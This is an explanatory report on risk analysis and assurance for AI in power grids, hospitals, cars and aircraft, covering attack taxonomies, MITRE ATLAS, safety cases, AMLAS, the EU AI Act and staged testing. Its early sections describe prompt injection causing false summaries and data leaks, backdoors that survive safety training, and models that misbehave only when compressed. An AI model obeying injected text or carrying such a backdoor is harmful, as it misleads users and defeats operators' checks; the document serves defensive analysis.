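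### The main classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may aim to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, extract private information or, with generative AI, bypass restrictions on misuse. The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from little or none in a "black-box" attack to complete in a "white-box" attack. Analysts study white-box attacks to see how a system would perform in the worst case.

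In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a deployed model so that it gives the wrong answer. The change may be too small for a person to notice. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, because attackers can develop an attack on a substitute model that may also work on the real one. If they can query the real model, they typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Evasion in practice is often much cruder than in research papers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. Attackers had manipulated 100 of them with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. An analyst who considers only mathematically optimised inputs will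 overestimate the effort an attack requires.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or changes training examples. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary performance checks usually reveal, while targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears, so a standard test is unlikely to expose it.

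Operators of industrial plants often retrain the systems that detect cyberattacks on plant controls, using data collected during operation, because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe research where an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being collected, so that the detector learns to accept them and later misses a real attack. Retraining is a sensible way to handle drift, but it exposes the detector to this attack unless operators also protect the new data.

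In an indirect prompt injection attack, a third party places instructions in a document, email or web page that a language model will read. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel. The victim is often the model's own user. Researchers have used this attack to make models give false summaries, suppress sources and leak private data. In a hospital, hidden text in a referral letter might cause a model to leave an allergy out of its summary.

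The consequences of prompt injection depend on what the model can do. CISA and its partners report that language models in industrial organisations typically serve the business side, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery. Even on the business side, a false summary of maintenance records could lead an engineer to the wrong decision. An AI agent with access to switching equipment could carry out the injected instructions directly. Filters and special training reduce the risk but do not eliminate it, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and restrict what a model can do after reading untrusted material.

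Few operators train their own models from scratch, so an attacker in the supply chain may tamper with a model, dataset or software library before the operator receives it. Engineers can read open-source code for signs of tampering, but they may not be able to find a vulnerability by reading a model's numerical weights. Some backdoors survive later safety training. Theorists have described backdoors that no test could detect, though nobody has yet shown that these are practical.

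Compressing a model after testing creates another gap. Developers often reduce a model's numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper equipment, and researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but harmfully once compressed. A utility that tests only the original would miss this behavior in the compressed version it installs.

### ATLAS and the evidence behind each technique

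The NIST taxonomy classifies the possible kinds of attack. MITRE maintains a more practical catalogue, ATLAS, of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, based on real incidents and realistic demonstrations. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Two ATLAS tactics are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model.

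ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to roughly 101, grouped under 16 tactics, by May 2026 (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*, glossary entry). As with the hazard catalogues, the count reflects how much people have documented, so this increase does not show that risk rose by 50%.

The maturity label that MITRE added to each technique in 2025 is more useful for risk analysis. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "demonstrated" and "realized" indicate stronger evidence. Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The labels help analysts decide what to examine first, but they describe past use. A single incident can move a technique from "feasible" to "realized", and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

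ATLAS also reflects the experience of its contributors. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include five banks and a hospital company, but no electricity utility or carmaker, so a utility should expect to add its own techniques.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

Traffic signs are a good test of how well laboratory attacks work on real products. Researchers have repeatedly used printed stickers and posters to make computer vision models miss or misread signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions.

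In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold more widely. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera, and developed each on two publicly available vision models. They then tried the stickers on four car models from 2023 and 2024 whose software they could not inspect. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, making 30 combinations of attack, vision model, car and sign. The team tested each combination in three drives.

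Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains much of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been visible for only one second and then hidden for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign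 appear, because that attack has to work only once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it would succeed 65% of the time.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The only car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the only car fooled by any attack had it. Something else must have protected the first car and made the second vulnerable.

The study is good evidence that a success rate from a laboratory model does not transfer directly to a product, but much weaker evidence that attacks on cars are unlikely. An attacker does not pick a combination at random, so the 6.67% average is not the chance that a real attack would succeed. Someone with access to the vulnerable model of car could try all six stop-sign attacks and then use one of the two that work. The team also tested existing attacks without adapting them to the cars, and drove in bright sunshine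 at only 5 mph, which probably gave the cameras more chances to spot each sign than at normal speed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts all sales of five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Bringing attack into the risk analysis

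Analysts usually examine attacks through threat modelling. They work out who might attack a system, what access those people have or could gain, and what they could achieve with it. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to include ATLAS techniques in this work and to update their threat models regularly. For the invented detector that can open circuit breakers, a first version might look like this:

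| Route | What the attacker needs | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Access to the sensors on a line or to their data link | The model misses a fallen line or cuts off a sound one |
| Training data | A way to alter recordings used for retraining | The model learns to treat one kind of fault as normal |
| Hidden instructions | A way to place text in documents that an AI assistant reads | The assistant wrongly reports that a line is clear |
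| Supply chain | Access to a supplier's model or updates | Every detector with the update fails on a chosen signal |

Without reliable data on how often attacks occur, the team can rank these routes by the minimum capability an attacker would need and by the worst plausible consequence. Tampering with the sensors on one line might take modest skill, but the harm would be local. Corrupting a supplier's update would be much harder, but it could affect a whole region at once, so a utility may reasonably spend more on preventing it.

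Khlaaf warns against relying on the scoring systems that security teams often use for such rankings, because the scores are subjective and rate individual vulnerabilities instead of weaknesses in the overall design. The ranking above is also subjective, but another analyst can dispute a statement such as "this requires access to the supplier" more easily than a score of seven.

Defending a model against attack can also make accidents more likely. Adversarial training, one of the more durable defences, adds manipulated examples to the training data, but it usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose 100 power lines fall each year and the defence lowers the detection rate from 95% to 93%. The utility would then miss two more fallen lines a year. Judged by missed lines alone, the defence is worthwhile only if it prevents attacks that would have caused more than two misses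 a year on average. To decide whether to use it, the team has to estimate how many such misses it would prevent, even if the estimate is uncertain.

### Whether a threat is a kind of hazard

Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. Security specialists traditionally guard the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Khlaaf nevertheless argues that a threat can count as a type of hazard, and that threat modelling therefore belongs inside a wider safety assessment when harm is the main concern. Specialists call this approach security-informed safety.

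The main argument for analysing safety and security together is that their measures can conflict. Suppose engineers program a power line's breaker to open whenever it loses contact with the sensors, because a fallen line might otherwise stay live. An attacker could then black out a neighbourhood just by blocking the signal. A security team working alone might have the breaker stay closed instead, which would bring back the original danger. Only people who consider both problems are likely to find a better design, such as a second sensor that uses a different link.

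There are also good reasons to keep safety and security analysis partly separate. Vassilev and colleagues write that work on attacks is not a subset of work on safety or any other desirable property of AI systems, and does not fully achieve any of them. A list of physical hazards could omit data theft because it may injure nobody, yet CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use centralised plant data to plan more precise disruption. The methods also differ, because safety engineers can learn a great deal from years of operating records, while security teams have to keep up with what attackers have recently learned.

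Much of the dispute comes from the word "hazard". If it means a dangerous state, such as a fallen power line that stays live, then an attack is one possible cause, alongside ice and a broken sensor. Safety and security teams can then share one list of hazards. They still need different methods to judge how likely each cause is, and the security team needs an additional list for losses such as stolen patient records.

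### When an analyst may set attack aside

No team can investigate every conceivable attack, and cost is a legitimate reason to exclude some. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before deployment partly because it can make an attack harder than would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt. They add that organisations may need other measures when they trust a model with high-stakes decisions.

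An attacker may have an easier way to cause the same harm than attacking the AI, such as covering a single stop sign with a bag so that drivers miss it. Attacks on the AI still matter where they would spread further or stay hidden for longer. A corrupted software update could affect thousands of cars before anyone traced the cause, whereas passers-by would soon notice the bag.

It is safest to rule out an attack for reasons that do not depend on the attacker's skill or budget. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in, and keeping conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. If the AI system has no way to send commands to a breaker, an attacker who compromises it cannot use it to open the breaker directly.

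An exclusion based on effort is more fragile, because AI tools can lower the cost of an attack. The published grid case made such an exclusion in 2023, dismissing crafted inputs because they would be so hard to make and get into the system. Suppose an attacker would gain $1 million from a successful attack and expects a 10% chance of success, so the attempt is worth $100,000. If it requires $300,000 of skilled labour, the attacker has no financial reason to try. If AI tools reduce the cost to $50,000, the attempt becomes profitable even though the utility's defences have not changed. Politically motivated groups that want to cause damage may never have been deterred by the cost, but cheaper tools let less skilled groups join them.

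MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and new techniques that rely on AI. The release also adds campaigns against US water utilities, though MITRE's summary does not describe those as AI-assisted. These entries show that attackers already use AI and that essential services are targets, but not how much the cost of an attack has fallen, so an analyst cannot simply scale up an older estimate of its likelihood.

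AI now helps attackers more with breaking into networks, finding software flaws and writing code than with physical work, such as climbing a pole to tamper with a sensor. A team that ruled out an attack in 2023 because it took too much effort should therefore check whether that effort was digital or physical.

The published grid detector only raises an alarm, so excluding some attacks from its risk analysis may still be justified. Suppressing an alarm does harm only if a line also falls, so the attacker would have to bring one down or wait for one to fall. False alarms would be a more immediate problem, because they could overwhelm the operators. If the utility later lets the model open breakers by itself, an attacker who can fool it could cut power to a home ventilator without waiting for a fault, and the original reason for excluding attacks would no longer be sufficient.

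## Assurance and the safety case

A hazard analysis helps a hospital or utility identify what could go wrong and estimate roughly how often. Someone must then decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. Assurance means providing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It requires a rule for how much risk to tolerate and a sound argument that the system meets that rule.

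Organisations should set their risk criteria during planning and compare the analysed risks with them later, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A team that waits for the results can choose criteria that its system already meets.

### How much risk to tolerate

British safety law expects employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, also regards a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

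Another rule is that a new system must be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway engineers have long used a version of this rule, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles, which are to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Other sectors use a fixed numerical limit. Designers of large airliners must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

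These rules can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a breast-screening service examines 100,000 women a year, of whom 800 have cancer. Two radiologists read every X-ray, and together they miss 80 cancers. The service wants to replace one radiologist with an AI model, and either the remaining radiologist or the model could recall a woman for more tests. Trials suggest this pairing would miss 76 cancers a year.

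The service could also keep a second radiologist for women with dense breast tissue, where the model performs worst. That would find ten more cancers a year for £200,000, or £20,000 each. The service could hardly call that cost grossly disproportionate, so under ALARP it has to pay. Suppose, finally, that the health ministry has set a target of missing at most 8% of cancers, which is 64.

| Arrangement | Cancers missed | No worse than now (80) | ALARP | Fixed target (64) |
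|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and the model | 76 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The same, with a second radiologist for dense tissue | 66 | Pass | Pass, if no other affordable improvement remains | Fail |

A new arrangement can also meet the fixed target but perform worse than the one it replaces. At a better service, where two radiologists miss only 50 cancers, an arrangement that missed 60 would meet the target but leave ten more women undiagnosed.

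Total harm can fall while some people face more risk. The fall from 80 missed cancers to 76 might mean that the new pairing finds 34 women whom two radiologists would have missed, and misses 30 whom they would have found. If most of those 30 attend the one clinic with an older X-ray machine, the service has become more dangerous for that clinic's patients. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet could injure fewer people than human drivers do and still drag a pedestrian in a way that no alert driver would.

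A replacement system should usually perform at least as well as the current one, checked separately for each important group, and its remaining risk should then be reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Requiring only that it be no worse would allow a bad service to stay bad. A fixed target is most useful where there is nothing to compare the new system with, but testing alone cannot confirm a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

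### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this service will miss no more cancers with the model than without it". The evidence includes test results, records and analyses. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted. A test report alone is not a safety case, because it might show that a model finds 85% of cancers without explaining why 85% is enough for a particular clinic and its staff.

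Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. A reviewer can then point to the exact link that looks weak.

The best-known method for learned models is AMLAS, from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with its own pattern of argument, and developers work through them while they build the model. If a late stage reveals a problem, they go back to an earlier one. Applied to the invented screening service, with "no worse than now" as the rule, a very small case might look like this:

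| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | One radiologist and the model together miss at most 80 cancers a year | A description of the clinics, machines, patients and reading procedure | The radiologist reads each image before seeing the model's result |
| 2. Safety requirements | The service meets that limit if the model finds at least half of the cancers that the radiologist misses | Expert review and a simulation of the service | A radiologist working with the model still misses about 160 cancers a year |
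| 3. Data | The images represent the service's patients and machines, and the labels are right | An audit of the images, biopsy results and several years of follow-up | No important group is missing |
| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model by a suitable method | A record of their choices and results on internal test data | They did not tune the model to the internal test data |
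| 5. Verification | The model meets the requirement on images kept back from its developers | It finds 84 of the 160 cancers that the radiologist missed | Next year's images will resemble these |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets the requirement once the service has installed it | Tests on the service's own computers, including images from unapproved machines | Staff send every image that the model rejects to a second radiologist |

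The requirement in stage 2 comes from the limit of 80 missed cancers. One radiologist alone misses 160 of the 800, so the model has to find at least 80 of those. Its overall detection rate would be a poor substitute, because a model that found the same 640 cancers as the radiologist and no others would score 80% but prevent no missed diagnoses.

Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about performance measures in general. They want requirements to focus on the outputs that matter for safety, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70. They also require the model to be robust, meaning that it performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For example, the screening model would have to meet its requirement on every approved type of X-ray machine.

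In stage 3, developers examine whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney injury, trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. Labels can matter just as much. In another study they cite, a model for reading eye images made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels based on a majority vote of three specialists with labels that the same specialists had agreed on through discussion. The problem is worse in breast screening. If the labels record only the cancers that radiologists found at the time, the data contain no examples of the cancers they missed, which are the ones the model is meant to catch. Developers therefore need years of follow-up data to identify those cancers.

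The safety case's most important assumption is that the safety requirements of the wider system are right, including how much risk is acceptable, because AMLAS takes these as given. If the service had overlooked the harm done by false alarms, a developer could complete all six stages without noticing. Whether 84 out of 160 is far enough above 80 to rule out luck is a separate, statistical question.

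*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a model that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The method calls for 34 separate items of evidence. The system is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under a deliberately narrow set of conditions, so the case shows that a small team can do the work but provides much less evidence about whether the result would hold on a public road.

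AMLAS is also limited in scope, because Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. It suits a model that reads X-rays or monitors a power line much better than it suits a language model that answers engineers' questions, because a requirement such as "finds at least half of the missed cancers" has no obvious counterpart when the output is free text.

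### Road vehicles, medical devices and aircraft

Safety cases are central to the standards for automated vehicles. UL explains that UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, lists the topics a safety case must address and lets the developer choose how to address them. UL Standards & Engagement reports an example from a presentation by Koopman, in which a developer might argue that the vehicle steers around any pedestrian it detects and stops if it cannot. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Its third edition, from March 2023, added coverage of self-driving lorries and requirements for what happens to the safety case after an incident. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still listed that edition as current in 2026.

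ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI inside road vehicles more generally. It extends two older standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and one for weaknesses that exist without any fault, like those in the Cruise crash. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI, control its data and training, and assemble an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a step below a full international standard. Both documents are voluntary. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal rules, so no federal regulator has to approve a safety case before a car goes on sale.

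Medical regulators do approve products in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has focused on changes to approved models. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress created this power in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. For many devices, the original application applies a form of the "no worse" rule, since the manufacturer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

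Aviation regulators traditionally expect developers to trace each line of software back to its requirements, which is impossible for a trained network. For such networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", in which applicants would show that their data cover the operating conditions, that they controlled the training process, that the model performs well on new data, and that it still does so after conversion to run on the aircraft's hardware. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, for systems that assist a human. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that share tasks with a human, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI.

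These regimes therefore have rather different requirements. A developer who follows UL 4600 has great freedom in how to argue that a system is safe and faces little outside scrutiny. An aircraft manufacturer faces far more scrutiny, but EASA's approach concentrates on disciplined development, and a well-run process can still produce a model with a dangerous gap. The FDA handles updates better than either.

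### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act applies across sectors. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes safety components of critical infrastructure and AI used in robot-assisted surgery in the "high-risk" category. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, make it keep logs, write instructions for users, design it for human oversight, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, using measures and thresholds fixed in advance.

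According to VDE, a German engineering association, a provider may not market a system whose residual risk is unacceptable. VDE notes that the Act gives no order of priority for reducing risks, but EN 18228, one of the standards for the Act, puts safe design first, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. The Act also doesn't set a test for acceptable risk, so the provider largely has to choose between ALARP, "no worse" and a fixed target.

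Under the 2024 text of the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk AI systems for much infrastructure, such as electricity supply, assess their own compliance without an outside body. AI in medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those devices, which often involves an independent body. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticise this reliance on older product laws because this approach sorts systems by risk without properly considering the risks specific to AI.

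The EU has postponed these duties. The original Act would have applied them from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

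Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The latest update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows that they had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

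The amendment also changes who has to comply. A system already on the market or in service before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. A privately owned utility that installs a line-monitoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years under the exemption. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission will write the AI requirements into the machinery law. Aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account, so those requirements will apply to aircraft through EASA's regime.

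Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, suppliers don't yet have to comply with them in late 2026, so a hospital or utility in Europe can't treat a supplier's compliance as evidence. Other laws on products and workplaces still apply.

### A document written to persuade

The main criticism of safety cases is that setting out to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers who try to show that a system is safe will usually find a way to do so, so Leveson recommends that they try to show it is unsafe.

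The classic example is the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified when it handed over its work.

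Besides bias, Haddon-Cave found incompetence, and blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry. A team that cared so little might have produced an equally bad hazard analysis in any format. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". He also warned that diagrams of claims and evidence can tempt people to start from the conclusion.

A team can become complacent about a new AI system even without a 30-year record, because the system has an impressive test score or because hundreds of hospitals already use it, as hundreds did with Epic's first sepsis model.

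### Whether the remedies work

Independent review is one remedy, but formal independence is not enough. For the Nimrod, the ministry hired the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Reviewers also need the time and expertise to check the evidence, and the power to refuse approval without losing their next contract. Self-assessment, which the EU allows for much infrastructure, provides none of this unless the provider or its customer arranges it.

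A second approach is to build the search for counter-arguments into the case. Beside each claim, engineers write down reasons it might be false, often called defeaters, and either answer them or leave them visible. One defeater for the screening case is that radiologists may read less carefully once they know a model will check the same image. Suppose this raises the number of cancers the radiologist misses from 160 to 200. If the model still finds 52.5% of them, the pair will miss 95 and do worse than two radiologists. An assumption in stage 2 of the original case would have hidden this risk. Writing down the defeater would show the service that it needs to measure how radiologists perform with the model in place.

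Psychology gives this approach some support. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students with firm views on the death penalty read mixed evidence about it. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce their bias. Asking whether they would have judged the same study as favorably if it had found the opposite reduced it much more. Who raises the objections also seems to matter. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who really disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than one told to play the part. A safety team would therefore do better to invite a radiologist who dislikes the project than to assign one of its own members to act as critic.

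None of those experiments involved safety engineers, and there is little direct evidence that reviewed safety cases lead to fewer accidents than other ways of approving a system. Accidents are too rare, and the sectors that use safety cases differ in too many other ways, for a simple comparison. Regulators could get some evidence sooner by planting known errors in a case and counting how many the reviewers find. Until they do, the strongest reason to want a written case, though a modest one, is that other people can check its reasoning. Haddon-Cave could trace what went wrong with the Nimrod's case because the reasoning was written down, and a good reviewer could have done the same before the aircraft crashed.

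### When the model changes after approval

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. Software suppliers often release new versions, and a learned model's behaviour on particular inputs can change even when its average score stays the same.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128* of the Act gives a change of software architecture or of intended purpose as examples. Changes that result from a system learning in use are exempt if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them. The FDA's change control plans work on a similar principle. Approving changes in advance can make a system safer, because a manufacturer that found a dangerous weakness might otherwise delay the repair to avoid a new application.

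The weakness of such a plan is that it protects only what it measures. In the screening example, suppose the model at first finds 600 of the 640 cancers that the radiologist finds and 84 of the 160 that the radiologist misses, for a total of 684 out of 800, or 85.5%. After an update, it finds 616 of the 640 and 68 of the 160, which is again 684. A plan that requires the model to find at least 85% of cancers would allow the update. But the radiologist and the model together now miss 92 cancers a year, up from 76 before the update and more than the 80 that two radiologists missed. The plan should have required repeating the test from stage 5 of the safety case, which measures what the model adds to the radiologist's work.

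Updating one AI system can also disrupt others that nobody has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a Brussels think-tank paper with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that rating to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third's output to help allocate beds. The supplier of the first system then releases an update that makes the risk rating more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows an agreed plan, so it probably does not count as a substantial modification under the law.

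Suppose the old version rated 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 120. At least 80 patients will now get looser alarm settings on the ward. Those settings may be right for many of them, but the supplier of the ward system tested its alarms with the old ratings. Nobody has checked the new combination, even though each supplier can truthfully state that its own product complies.

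CERRE points out that suppliers also have a strategic choice about how broadly to define their original assessment. A broad assessment lets them make more changes later without a new one, while a narrow assessment leaves more of the work to whoever modifies the system. Even with small changes, it can be unclear whether a new assessment is needed. For example, a customer might lower a score threshold through the ordinary settings menu, which alters the risk without altering any code or data.

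The hospital is the only party that can see all four systems, so it needs a safety case for the whole pathway that lists which system depends on which output. Its contracts could require suppliers to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available. Staff could then run the new risk rating on last month's patients, count how many alarm settings would change, and have clinicians examine those patients' records before the update goes live.

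## Testing in simulators, sandboxes and limited releases

Developers can test some of the assumptions in a safety case only by putting the system to use. One example is how carefully radiologists read images when a model reads them too. Such tests can hurt people, so developers usually start where a mistake is harmless and move towards real use in steps.

### From the test bench to the working plant

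CISA and its partners recommend that operators of industrial control systems test AI in stages. Operators start on equipment built for testing, where a crude set-up is acceptable because it lets them repeat tests quickly. As the system matures, they move to more realistic equipment that is still separate from the working plant. This stage can include "hardware in the loop" testing, which connects real devices to a simulated plant. Operators should try the AI system in the plant itself only after sufficient testing at this stage. The guidance is voluntary and does not define "sufficient".

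It also contains little about how to test the system once it reaches the plant. The last three rows of this table show the three main ways developers can do this.

| Setting | How it works | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI system runs against a computer model of a plant, road or patient | Responses to rare or dangerous events, repeated thousands of times | Anything the computer model leaves out |
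| Test rig with real hardware | Real controllers or sensors exchange signals with a simulated plant | Delays, incompatible equipment, lost commands | Conditions that the simulated plant does not reproduce |
| Shadow mode | The system receives live data, but its outputs affect nothing | Accuracy and false alarms on local data | How people respond to the outputs, and what the system's own actions would cause |
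| Supervised trial | Staff use the system for real work, and a qualified person approves each output | How people work with the system | How it performs once the checks become lighter |
| Staged rollout | The operator widens use in steps, each conditional on the results of the last | Problems that appear only with more sites, users or time | Harms too rare or too slow to appear before the next step |

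Suppose a utility tests the hypothetical detector that can open circuit breakers by itself. In a simulator, engineers can bring down an icy line 10,000 times without endangering anyone. But they need to program how ice changes the current. If they use the same dry-weather recordings that the developers used for training, the simulator will lack the same information about ice that the model lacks, and 10,000 successes will be very weak evidence that the detector works on real icy lines.

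A test rig would show whether the command reaches a real breaker in time. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects do not need modelling. Physical effects do need modelling here, because a breaker takes time to move and can jam.

The utility could run the detector in shadow mode for a winter and record each time it would have opened a breaker. Sending crews to those lines would reveal false alarms but not missed faults, since the detector gives no signal either when a line is sound or when it misses a fallen one. To find the missed faults, the utility would also have to compare the record with repair logs and customer calls.

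Shadow mode also can't test how a system responds to the effects of its own actions. Opening a breaker redirects power through neighbouring lines, which changes the signals the detector receives next. In shadow mode the detector's commands aren't carried out, so those changes don't occur. Moving from shadow mode to real control is therefore a large step, and the agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

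A supervised trial reduces this danger but tests a slightly different system. If an operator takes a minute to approve each command, a fallen power line stays live for that minute. The trial would understate the automatic version's speed and provide little evidence about the effects of mistakes that the operator caught.

### What a regulatory sandbox does

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. It is a legal arrangement, so it can include any of the tests above or none.

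Some sandboxes suspend a rule that would otherwise block the product, while others leave the rules in place and help companies and regulators work out how those rules apply. Either kind can produce safety evidence, but only if somebody designs a test and collects the data, so a hospital should not treat a supplier's participation in a sandbox as evidence that the product is safe.

Utah's scheme is of the first kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the state makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating, and that taking part does not mean the state endorses the product.

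The EU AI Act provides for both sandboxes and tests outside them. Article 57 requires national sandboxes, in which a company and an authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system before it goes on the market. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use to help show that it complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes to others.

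Article 60 covers tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Under the 2024 text, a company testing a stand-alone high-risk system needs an approved test plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The company must report serious incidents, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

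A detector that only raises alarms can meet that last condition, because an operator can ignore a false alarm. The condition is much harder to meet if the detector opens breakers. The utility can restore the power, but that may come too late for someone whose home ventilator has stopped.

A sandbox can also consist of discussions rather than a live test. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran a pilot of this kind on AI in the nuclear sector and published the results in 2023. Regulators, companies and AI specialists discussed how an operator might justify particular uses of AI, including a robot working in a confined space. Such discussions can expose a weak safety argument without the expense of a live test, but they provide no data on how often a system would fail.

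### What the AI Airlock found

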